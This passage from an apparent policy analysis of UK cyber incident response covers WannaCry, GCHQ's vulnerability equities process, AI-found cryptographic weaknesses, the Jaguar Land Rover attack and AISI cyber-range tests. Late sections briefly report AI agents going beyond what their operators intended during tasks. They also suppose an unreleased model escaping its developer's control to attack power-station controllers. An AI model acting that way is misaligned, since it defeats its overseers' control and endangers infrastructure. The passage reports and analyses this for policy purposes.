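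Intelligence probably mattered most in working out who was responsible. On the Monday after the attack, the NCSC said that it could not "rule out anything". Lord Ahmad, a Foreign Office minister, later announced that the centre thought it "highly likely" that the North Korean hackers known as the Lazarus Group were behind WannaCry (ITPro, *NHS ransomware*). Ben Wallace, then Security Minister, had suggested the same in October 2017. The NCSC's *2018 Annual Review* (2018) confirms that the public accusation was based on its assessments, but an outsider can't easily tell how much those assessments relied on secret sources.

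Knowing that North Korea was responsible helped ministers decide how to respond to the country. This knowledge came months too late to help hospitals, which would have needed the same patch whoever had made the worm. The NCSC argues that identifying an attacker can reveal what the attacker wants and so help to limit the damage. That is more likely to be true when people are still directing the attack.

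GCHQ could not provide information about the hospitals themselves. Nobody at the centre of the health service had a full list of trusts' computers, so the National Crime Agency had to collect details from each site. On Sunday officials were still asking every trust which of its scanners and other diagnostic machines the worm had infected. The NCSC also had no authority over the NHS, so it could recommend a patch but not order a hospital to install it.

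A cyber centre outside GCHQ would have had the same gaps, so WannaCry is weak evidence against putting the NCSC inside GCHQ. It isn't strong evidence in favour either, because a private researcher made the most useful technical discovery, and NHS staff and their suppliers did most of the repair work.

### What changed afterwards

The health service wrote a "Cyber Handbook" to settle who leads in a major cyber incident. The health department would be in charge, and NHS England would coordinate the response through its usual emergency team. The department and the main NHS bodies rehearsed this in December 2017, and Smart recommended annual rehearsals. He doesn't list the NCSC among the participants, which is a little surprising, although the department had added the centre to its own incident plan.

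NHS Digital began running its security helpline around the clock and set up text alerts for use when email was down. Trusts now had 48 hours to confirm that they had plans to act on the most serious warnings. The government allocated £21 million to major trauma centres and ambulance trusts, and later agreed a deal with Microsoft to move the NHS to Windows 10. The NCSC and the police adopted the six categories of incident in January 2018.

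*Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018), a report by MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, called the NHS lucky that the attack had come on a Friday afternoon in summer and that Hutchins had stopped it fairly quickly. It also complained that, nearly a year after the attack, the department and the NHS still had not agreed their plans for applying the lessons.

Smart also recommended that NHS Digital eventually be able to cut off an organisation, or a whole part of the country, to contain a virus. This would have filled one of the gaps in authority that WannaCry exposed. But some trusts that disconnected themselves from N3 in May 2017 disrupted their own services by doing so. Anyone using the new power would need to know which patients depended on the connection, and in 2017 only the hospitals could have told them.

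## Software flaws, secrecy and the cryptography findings of December 2026

WannaCry used a flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret for its own use. GCHQ looks for similar flaws. Its intelligence staff can use one to get into a terrorist suspect's phone, but only until the phone's maker finds out and fixes it. The NCSC usually prefers to tell the maker, because criminals might find the same flaw and use it against a hospital.

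The director of GCHQ is responsible for both jobs, and critics see this as a conflict of interest. GCHQ's answer is the equities process, a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret.

### How GCHQ decides whether to keep a flaw

GCHQ published the process in November 2018, a year after the US government published its own, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. In the announcement, carried in Wired-Gov's *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*, GCHQ acknowledged that it does not disclose every flaw it finds. A decision can pass through three bodies:

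1. The **Equities Technical Panel**, a group of experts, assesses the flaw and tries to agree on what to do.
2. The **GCHQ Equity Board** takes the case if the panel can't agree. It can include people from other agencies and departments.
3. The **Equities Oversight Committee** is the last stage, where the decision rests with the chief executive of the NCSC.

NCSC staff take part at every stage, according to IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. This gives them more power than critics sometimes suppose, although the NCSC's chief executive still reports to the director of GCHQ.

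The panels consider whether anyone could fix the flaw or reduce the harm it might do, how much the agencies need it for intelligence, and how dangerous it would be to leave it open, including how likely somebody else is to find it. For example, if GCHQ finds a flaw in a home router and the manufacturer can send every customer a fix overnight, there is a good case for disclosure. But if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt and nobody can write a fix, disclosure might mainly help attackers.

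GCHQ's default is to disclose software flaws. It needs a "clear and overriding" national security reason to keep one secret, according to *The Equities Process*, by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO oversees the intelligence agencies' use of their powers and provides the outside check on this process. GCHQ must review its decisions within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

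Flaws that outsiders report to the NCSC are exempt from the process, and the NCSC promises to disclose them, according to Townsend in SecurityWeek. Without this promise, a researcher who found a flaw in a hospital's booking system might worry that reporting it would give GCHQ a new spying tool.

The public has little evidence of how this works in practice. In 2016, before the NCSC opened, GCHQ said it had disclosed more than 20 flaws so far that year, including a serious one in the Firefox browser (Security Affairs' *The British GCHQ has disclosed dozens vulnerabilities this year* (2016)). It didn't say how many it had kept secret, so the public can't tell what share of the flaws it knew about were disclosed.

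### The argument for taking the NCSC out

Emily Taylor, an associate fellow at the think tank Chatham House, argued for separation soon after WannaCry, in an article that Almendron republished. She said the NCSC could not do its job of telling companies like Microsoft about serious flaws if it was also hoarding flaws for GCHQ, its parent organisation. She also argued that GCHQ could not assume the flaws it kept would stay secret, since even the NSA had lost control of its tools.

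Taylor also thought that the arrangement could cause leaks. People who join the NCSC to make networks safer may be unhappy about leaving flaws unfixed, and because it is difficult to object inside an intelligence agency, some might eventually take their complaints outside it. She proposed making the NCSC independent.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a technology industry group, made a narrower complaint in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*. It welcomed the process's publication but objected that nearly all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence agencies. It wanted seats for industry and non-governmental organisations.

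In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, responded to the argument that the NCSC should be independent. He said that if it were separate, the rest of the intelligence community would keep looking for flaws, but the NCSC would be less likely to see them or "have a voice in how they're handled". He also told reporters that GCHQ would "almost certainly" disclose a flaw like the one behind WannaCry, because it could spread so easily from machine to machine (Bailiwick Express).

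Levy is right that moving the NCSC would not stop GCHQ looking for flaws. But ministers could still give a separate agency a say in how those flaws are handled. The American process names the government bodies that take part, as The Cipher Brief noted when the US government published it, and they include the Department of Homeland Security, which is separate from the NSA. Taking part is only useful, though, if the intelligence staff share every flaw they find, and people who work in the same organisation are more likely to notice when one is missing.

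Ministers could also strengthen the NCSC without moving it out of GCHQ. Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, contains the national cyber centre much as GCHQ contains the NCSC. Its review board has two chairs, one from the cyber centre and one from signals intelligence, and refers a decision elsewhere if it can't reach a consensus. On paper, the British system gives the defensive side more power, since the head of the NCSC has the final say. Its weaker point is that outsiders can't see how often he overrules the intelligence side.

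### What the AI companies found

The equities process is mainly for flaws in products, which a manufacturer can usually patch. In late 2026 AI models found a different kind of weakness, in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. No single company can patch that, so everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, a set of replacement methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected methods, explain how the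 models had found the weaknesses or give the dates of the discoveries.

By then officials had been issuing warnings for three days, and the warnings were easy to confuse with a separate piece of research:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers on a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards |
| 1 December | Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, says that the papers do not threaten the standards |
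| 2 December | The NSA and two other US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use; the NCSC advises urgent action |
| 3 December | Whitehouse confirms to journalists that the discovery is real and separate from Anthropic's papers |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announce that they made the discoveries |

The American announcements caused some of the confusion. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the three agencies jointly said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented this as the NSA disagreeing with its own government. The two messages are compatible, because an organisation can have time to replace its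 encryption and still need to start now. But anyone who saw only one of them could easily have panicked or done nothing.

### When Britain found out

Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He gave no date. The companies are also keeping the discovery dates secret, so outsiders can't work out how long the Americans waited before telling Britain.

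Whitehouse's statement of 1 December offers only a hint. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he dealt with Anthropic's published papers and that the NCSC told organisations to keep to their existing timetables. He may already have known about the other discovery and been unable to mention it. If he didn't know, Britain learned of a serious weakness in the encryption it was using no more than a day or two before the public did.

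This makes the case weaker evidence for GCHQ ownership than it first appears. One of the main arguments for putting the NCSC inside GCHQ was that allies would share secrets with it. An ally did so here, but a day's warning would not have been enough to protect much.

The classified briefing helped the NCSC clear up a misunderstanding. Anthropic's papers raised doubts about the replacement methods, while the NSA's warning concerned the methods people were trying to replace. An IT manager at a bank who confused the two might have postponed switching to the replacements. Whitehouse could tell journalists that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the papers.

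In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, gave three plausible explanations for the warnings: a new mathematical attack, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or a better way of correcting quantum computers' errors. He could find nothing public that made any of them more likely than the others.

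The American internet company Cloudflare had inside knowledge, as the intelligence agencies did. Its head, Matthew Prince, posted that the firm had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him naming the widely used methods that people should assume were affected, which Whitehouse would not do. Postlethwaite thought the tone of Prince's post slightly unhelpful, and Prince later moderated it. Still, a British company that wanted to know what to replace first would have learned more that week from Prince than from the NCSC.

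### What the NCSC told the public

Whitehouse told the public that there was no immediate threat. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and said people "should not worry about their bank account security". About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and people with reputable, automatically updated devices would get the remaining protection without doing anything. The Prime Minister's office gave similar advice and said it agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

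He declined to name the affected methods or to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

This was sensible advice for most people. A pensioner in Leeds can't replace her bank's encryption, so frightening her would have achieved nothing. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that independent experts were also calling for calm, because they had seen no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption.

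The reassurance is less convincing for information that has to stay secret for a long time. Whitehouse said the threat would remain "the domain of national security", which presumably means he expected only states to be able to exploit it. But the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. New encryption can't protect a copy that somebody has already taken. A stolen payment card number is worthless once the card expires, but stolen genetic test results will still identify the same patients, and their children, in 2046.

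The NCSC's timetable also looks odd beside the companies'. It still expects organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 and everything else by 2035. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) recounts that the NCSC set those dates in March 2025. Whitehouse insisted that the deadlines "aren't optional" but did not shorten them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what their models found, have brought their own move forward by several years and expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

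There may be a good reason for the difference, since two young software companies can change their systems faster than a water company with 30-year-old pumps, and a deadline that nobody can meet is not much use. The NCSC's dates are also close to those President Trump set for American agencies in June 2026. But a water company's directors would reasonably want to know whether the NCSC considered the discovery and decided that 2030 was soon enough, or simply kept the old date, and the NCSC has not explained this publicly.

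### Secrecy for defence and secrecy for spying

The December findings strengthen the argument that GCHQ has a conflict of interest. Its main work is reading other people's communications, so a weakness in common encryption could be more useful to it than almost any flaw in a phone.

No public evidence suggests that GCHQ has used the findings or wants to. The NCSC has told everyone to move to methods that the weaknesses don't affect, which an agency that cared only about spying would be unlikely to do. GCHQ also has a good defensive reason to hide the details, since publishing them before banks and hospitals had changed their encryption would help attackers. But an agency hoping to use the weaknesses would also keep them secret, so people outside GCHQ can't tell its motive from its silence.

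The equities process may not help much here, because GCHQ describes it as a way of handling flaws that the British intelligence community discovers, and American companies discovered these. The flaws therefore seem to fall outside the process, and neither GCHQ nor the NCSC has said whether any British panel considered them.

The NCSC promises to disclose whatever outsiders report to it. That is a good rule when a manufacturer can fix the problem before anyone else hears of it, but there is no manufacturer to tell about a weakness in mathematics. If Anthropic had reported its findings directly to the NCSC, the NCSC might have had to choose between breaking its promise and publishing something dangerous.

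An independent NCSC might have pressed harder for an explanation of the 2030 deadline, but the Americans would still have set the conditions on what it could say.

### Dependence on Washington

In this case, Britain was subject to decisions made elsewhere. American companies made the discoveries, the US government helped to decide what the public would hear, and the NCSC referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. GCHQ's mathematicians could check an attack themselves, and Whitehouse's confidence that the discovery was valid suggests they may have done so. They would still have needed the details from the Americans.

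The US government's control seems to extend beyond this one discovery. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays a report by the news site Axios that the NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The companies also reportedly told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. This is consistent with there being no immediate threat only if the extra power is a long way out of reach, and the public can't judge whether it is.

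In a faster emergency, this dependence could delay Britain's response. Suppose an unreleased American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking a type of controller that British power stations also use. The NSA might warn GCHQ within the hour. But the Energy Secretary would need to tell power station managers why they should disconnect their controllers, and the NCSC might first have to ask Washington how much of the reason it could share.

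Britain would still depend on a foreign developer if the NCSC moved to another department. Ministers could reduce that dependence by agreeing beforehand which facts the NCSC may pass to the operators of critical services without asking again. They could also ask developers to tell Britain directly when a finding affects systems everywhere. The developers already have a contact in London, at the AI Security Institute.

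### When flaws arrive by the thousand

GCHQ designed the equities process when finding a serious flaw took skilled people a long time. AI can find flaws much faster. Suppose GCHQ used a model that found 4,000 in a month. If the technical panel spent half an hour on each, it would need 2,000 hours, which is more than a working year. If GCHQ kept 400 secret, the panel would have to review those again within twelve months while new ones kept arriving.

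The published accounts also differ on how much work reaches senior people. IT Pro reports that decisions need approval from all three bodies, while Bailiwick Express says cases move up only if the people below can't agree. The process Bailiwick Express describes could handle a few hundred flaws a year, but the one IT Pro describes would leave the NCSC's chief executive little time to run the organisation.

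GCHQ could save most of this effort by disclosing every flaw automatically unless somebody made a case for keeping it secret. The argument for secrecy is also getting weaker. In 2018 GCHQ might have hoped that a flaw its best people had taken six months to find would stay hidden for years. If a model can find such a flaw in an afternoon, a hostile state or criminal gang with a similar model probably can too. Anthropic and OpenAI made much the same point about cryptography when they noted that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

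Disclosing thousands of flaws would create a different problem, because somebody has to install the patches. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to get ready for a rush of them. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes, then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Before WannaCry, there was one important patch that many NHS trusts failed to install in time. A hospital that received 300 in a week, some of which would mean switching off scanners, might reasonably ask which ten to install first.

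The NCSC is in a good position to answer that, and to ask manufacturers to spread out the less urgent patches. It could warn hospitals and power companies about the most dangerous flaws before it told everyone else. But it would judge flaws one at a time, and an AI agent might combine several that look harmless separately. One flaw might reveal the name of a hospital's backup server, a second might let an intruder log in to it as a guest, and a third might let that guest delete the backups. A panel that spent half an hour on each could easily rank all three as low priority.

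## The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by the Indian company Tata, accounted for about 4% of the UK's goods exports in 2024, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover threatens to hit British economic growth*. Hackers attacked its computer systems at the end of August 2025, and it made no cars for the next five weeks. Hospitals and power stations carried on as normal, but thousands of smaller companies depended on JLR for income. By the end of September, ministers were backing a £1.5 billion loan to JLR.

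### Five weeks without cars

As BTW Media reports, JLR shut down its own systems to limit the attack, and said on 2 September that the shutdown had severely disrupted production and sales. Its factories at Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton stood idle. Staff stayed at home, dealers couldn't register new cars and, at first, garages couldn't order parts.

The company extended the pause several times. On 25 September, in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), it reported that it could now process far more invoices and was clearing a backlog of payments to suppliers. The engine plant in Wolverhampton reopened first, in early October. JLR (2026) confirmed that production returned to normal only by mid-November.

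JLR (2025) put the direct cost of the incident at £196 million in the quarter to the end of September. The company lost £559 million after tax in that quarter, compared with a profit of £283 million a year earlier, but American tariffs were also hurting it.

The public still doesn't know how the attackers got in or whether they demanded a ransom. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to a loose group of hackers called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, but BTW Media points out that nothing on the public record establishes who did it. There is also no public evidence that the attackers used AI. Whether AI was involved would have made little difference to suppliers, who would have lost the same orders if a faulty AI system had stopped the same factories for five weeks.

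### The suppliers and the £1.9 billion estimate

WHS Plastics, a parts maker near Sutton Coldfield, had 2,000 employees and eight plants, and sold most of what it made to JLR. Its MP, Andrew Mitchell, raised its case in the Commons on 9 September. Other suppliers were smaller and had fewer resources. Some had less than a week's cash left by late September, according to a Reuters report cited in Business Today's *UK Aids Jaguar Land Rover With £1.5 Billion Guarantee* (2025).

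The government may not have heard about every supplier in trouble. In mid-September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked JLR whether confidentiality clauses, including some in insurance policies, were stopping suppliers from telling ministers and MPs about their difficulties.

The usual figure for the total damage is £1.9 billion, which would make this the most expensive cyberattack in British history. It comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grades cyber incidents by their cost and the number of people they affect. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, the centre uses six measures, including lost business at the victim and its suppliers, the immediate response and the cost of rebuilding computer systems. The centre counted more than 5,000 affected organisations and placed the attack in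 category 3 of its five-point scale, which is separate from the NCSC's six categories.

Red Hot Cyber's *$2.5 billion* (2025) gives two figures behind the estimate. JLR's British plants lost nearly 5,000 cars a week, which cost its UK operations about £108 million a week in fixed costs and lost profit. Five weeks at that rate comes to £540 million, less than a third of the total. The rest must come from the slow restart, the repairs, and the losses of suppliers, dealers and others. Those are harder to measure, and the centre's model gives a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion for the total. Wells (2025) says the cost could be higher if the attack reached the computers that run factory machinery.

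The centre made its estimate in October 2025, when it expected a full recovery in January 2026. JLR's production recovered sooner, so the figure may be a little high, unless suppliers took longer. The figure covers the whole economy, but Hodgson (2026), in *JLR’s Q2 results reveal recovery from costly cyber attack continues*, describes it as the cost to JLR alone. That would make the company's own loss look much bigger than it was and leave out the suppliers' losses.

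### Who did what

JLR and the security specialists working with it did most of what a technical lead would do, including deciding which systems to switch off and in what order to bring them back. The NCSC joined them on Wednesday 3 September and provided technical expertise. JLR also said it was working with "law enforcement", but did not name a force. It notified the Information Commissioner's Office as a precaution, before it was sure anyone had taken personal data.

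The Department for Business and Trade led the emergency response. Its officials met parts makers on 19 September. Four days later Peter Kyle, then Business Secretary, and Chris McDonald, the industry minister, visited JLR's headquarters and a supplier that makes sunroofs. The Treasury agreed to the loan guarantee. The vehicle licensing agency, the DVLA, found a technical way for JLR to start registering new cars again, so the company could sell those it had already built.

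COBR probably did not meet. Nobody mentioned COBR when Chris Bryant, a business minister, answered MPs' questions about the attack on 9 September (Westminster Brief, *Jaguar Land Rover Cyber-attack*, 2025). The government's later announcements describe daily contact with the company and nothing more formal. That fits the middle level of the crisis system, where one department manages the response.

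Military aid does not seem to have been considered. The closest anyone came to raising it in the debate was when Richard Foord, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked how business officials were working with the new Cyber & Specialist Operations Command. Bryant replied that his department dealt mainly with the science department and the Security Minister, though he agreed that the Ministry of Defence shared responsibility for keeping the country secure. A request for military aid would have had little chance under the ministry's criteria. JLR already had commercial specialists, and there was no obvious threat to life. Its suppliers mainly needed money, which the armed forces couldn't give them.

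### Advice without authority

The NCSC could only advise JLR, as with any private company. An MP asked Bryant whether JLR and Marks & Spencer, the retailer hacked earlier in the year, fell outside the law that sets security and reporting standards for essential services. Bryant said that was his understanding, and that the planned cyber security bill was meant for services such as energy and water. On that understanding, a company could be important enough to bring down national car production without having to meet the standards for a water company. City AM's *Jaguar Land Rover* reports that production fell by 27.1% in September.

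The NCSC could not give JLR orders, which mattered most when the company was choosing what to repair first. A supplier with six days' cash needed JLR's invoice system to work more than it needed to know how the hackers had got in. JLR did restore invoicing before it restarted the factories, and it had its own reasons to keep its suppliers in business. But if it had put its sales systems first, the NCSC could only have tried to persuade it otherwise.

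The government could act more freely where the decision was its own. It didn't need JLR's consent to change how the DVLA handled registrations, and it could choose whether to risk public money.

### The loan guarantee

Kyle announced the guarantee on 28 September. UK Export Finance, a government body that helps exporters to borrow, would promise to cover most of the banks' losses if JLR failed to repay a commercial loan. The main terms come from the UK government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee* and from ministers' letters to MPs:

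| Term | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Amount | Up to £1.5 billion |
| Repayment | Over five years |
| Lenders | HSBC, Mitsubishi UFJ and NatWest |
| Risk | The banks carry £300 million, which leaves up to £1.2 billion with UK Export Finance |
| Price | UK Export Finance receives a premium for the risk and its costs |
| Use of the money | JLR decides when to borrow and which suppliers to help |

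Ford had received a guarantee of this kind, for £1 billion, in July 2025. But JLR already had support from UK Export Finance (2025), and the extra amount would take the body beyond the limits it had agreed with the Treasury. Tim Reid, UK Export Finance's chief executive, thought the risk acceptable and the premium adequate, but he told Kyle on 25 September that he would need a written instruction to go ahead. Kyle gave it the next day in *UK Export Finance (UKEF) Support for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR)* (2025), citing the national interest and the companies that depended on JLR to survive.

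JLR had meanwhile arranged £2 billion of emergency borrowing for itself on 22 September. The guaranteed loan was in place in October, and at the end of September 2026 Hodgson found that JLR still listed it as undrawn. An undrawn loan can be useful, because a company with £1.5 billion in reserve can afford to pay its suppliers early. JEC's *JLR Reports Q2 FY26 Results* mentions that JLR set up a £500 million financing scheme for suppliers, and the guarantee may have made that easier. But none of the guaranteed money seems to have reached a supplier.

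### Complaints about speed and precedent

Derek Twigg, whose constituency includes the Halewood factory, complained on 9 September that ministers had still made no statement to Parliament more than a week after the attack. Two days later Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to ask the Chancellor whether she was considering support like that given during the Covid-19 pandemic. The loan guarantee came 17 days after his letter. Kyle later insisted in a letter, summarised in Beyond The Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025), that the government had acted "swiftly and decisively".

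Kyle took one day to answer Reid, which is fast for a decision about £1.5 billion. But by then the factories had been idle for almost four weeks, and the loan arrived at about the time they were starting up again.

The think tank RUSI's broader complaint, in *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover threatens to hit British economic growth* (2025), was that the state would presumably have taken charge if armed men had held the Solihull factory to ransom, whereas officials tend to be "in the room" as observers after a cyberattack. The comparison is a little unfair to the officials, because police can clear a building without the owner's help, but nobody in government could have rebuilt JLR's network without the people who ran it. RUSI has a stronger case about the money, since the government could have started planning for the suppliers on 2 September without access to JLR's systems.

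Byrne's committee welcomed the guarantee but asked why it had gone to JLR and not to the firms at risk. Kyle replied in an October letter, according to Beyond The Vote's summary, that JLR knew its suppliers and UK Export Finance did not. Checking each supplier would have taken a long time, and many small ones might have failed the credit tests. That is a reasonable defence of a hurried choice, but it is weaker for firms further down the supply chain. JLR may not know, for example, about a firm that makes springs for the company that makes its seats. Probably none of these lower-tier suppliers had received money through the guarantee by November, when Kyle told the committee that he didn't know how many had.

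The guarantee also set a precedent. Other large employers may now expect similar help and spend less on security, while a small firm that suffers the same attack can expect none. In *Why — and how — is the UK government helping Jaguar Land Rover?* (2025), Jamie MacColl of RUSI argued that JLR and Tata should have to be very open about the incident in return, so that taxpayers could see whether the two companies had been negligent and other businesses could learn from it.

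Ministers replied that the guarantee was "neither a grant nor a subsidy", because UK Export Finance charged a premium for it, and that letting the supply chain collapse would have cost far more. The premium meant that JLR did not get a gift, but the guarantee still set a precedent, because UK Export Finance would not have taken on the risk at any price without an order from a minister.

Parliament had little chance to object, because ministers did not give it the 14 sitting days' notice they normally give before taking on a liability of this sort. McDonald (2025), in *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability*, called this "regrettable" and blamed the urgency of the case. An administrative error also delayed the formal paperwork until 29 October.

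### Several at once

The NCSC's annual review for 2025 counted 429 incidents, of which 204, or about four a week, were nationally significant. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, that term covers the top three of the NCSC's categories. Most of the 204 presumably ended much sooner than JLR's, but if each had needed attention for five weeks, the NCSC would have had about 20 open at any time.

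Technical help would run short first. Oliver Neuberger of the consultancy Accenture told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in April 2026 that AI lets attackers launch many attacks in parallel (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The same security firms and NCSC staff would have to deal with all of them.

Suppliers would also have fewer ways to cope. When JLR stopped production, other British carmakers were still working, so a parts maker with several customers kept some of its income. If three carmakers had stopped together, that parts maker might have lost nearly all its income.

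The JLR guarantee alone took UK Export Finance past its limits, and three on the same terms would expose it to £3.6 billion of possible losses. Its guarantees are also for exporters. If hackers stopped a supermarket chain that sells only in Britain, the farmers and bakeries that supply it could be in as much trouble as JLR's parts makers, and ministers would need another way to help them.

During the September debate, an MP asked whether Pool Re, the publicly backed insurer for terrorist attacks, might also cover cyberattacks. Bryant said he did not have "the faintest idea" and promised to write to him. An insurance scheme could set the price and conditions before an attack, including the openness that MacColl wanted. It could also pay small suppliers directly, if they had joined.

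A wave of attacks on several industries would be a much better reason to call COBR than the JLR attack was. The business department would ask for money for factories while the Treasury tried to keep the banks running, and ministers would have to decide which industry the government helped first. Military help might also be useful, though more for moving food between warehouses than for repairing computers.

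## AI-assisted attacks in 2026 and the split between the NCSC and AISI

During 2026, British officials came to expect that many future attackers would use AI, although nobody has shown that the hackers who stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover did. Most of the evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested what new models could do, and the NCSC, which reported what attackers were doing to real organisations.

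### Mythos and the letter to business

On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish this range, in three of ten attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

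AISI stressed that the test was limited, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. In April, Mythos failed on a second range, built around industrial equipment, but in May AISI reported that a later version had finished both ranges.

AISI also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing by tracking the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The change raises the implied growth over a year from slightly less than threefold to nearly sixfold.

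Ministers responded in mid-April with an open letter to business leaders, and Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, wrote separately to the Financial Times. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) summarises the government's advice that boards should take cyber security seriously, get the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings. The government recommended the same steps against ordinary attacks. The advice was reasonable for the many firms that had never taken these steps, but a director whose company already had the certificate would have learned that the danger had grown and not what else to do about it.

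### Warnings and accidents over the summer

In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in an alert that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

The NCSC's figures linking about three quarters of infrastructure incidents to hostile states came from a lecture that Horne gave in the same month. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that the figures cover twelve months. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives the period as five months and attributes all the incidents to states, which makes the danger look considerably worse than Horne described.

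Some of the summer's most awkward incidents involved no hostile state or criminal. On 7 September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended during assigned tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such cases, including some from AISI's own tests in July.

### The NCSC's 2026 annual review

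The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, covers the year to the end of August 2026. Its figures are lower than the previous year's in two of the three main categories. The 2026 figures below come from Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, and the earlier ones from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*.

| | 2025 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the NCSC | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents that needed its support | 429 | 337 |
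| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

Nationally significant incidents fell by about 60%, yet at the launch Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The fall could reflect better defences, a change in how the NCSC classifies incidents, or an unusually bad year in 2025. Without an explanation for the fall, the figures can't show whether Britain had become safer.

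Horne based his forecast on the number of software flaws that AI was uncovering. The maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws as a result, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

The NCSC attached a level of confidence to most of its predictions:

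| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely |
| China intends to use AI against critical infrastructure | Highly likely |
| AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient, and let them work on a larger scale | Highly likely |
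| AI will act as a "force multiplier" | Almost certain |
| AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors want | Unlikely |

If the NCSC used these terms as British intelligence analysts normally do, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. Ministers used phrases that conveyed alarm but were too imprecise for a hospital to use in deciding how much to spend. Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that a breach of Britain's defences was "likely, if not inevitable" (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*). By the day of the review, he was calling a serious breach "extremely likely" and said that public bodies and companies were not ready for one (Stan, 2026, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*).

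The review also announced that the NCSC would use more AI itself. A trial called Project DROMOS had found hundreds of possible security problems in government systems. A £70 million centre will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. The NCSC will provide the platform and the intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build agents to work inside organisations.

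### The rise in attacks since September

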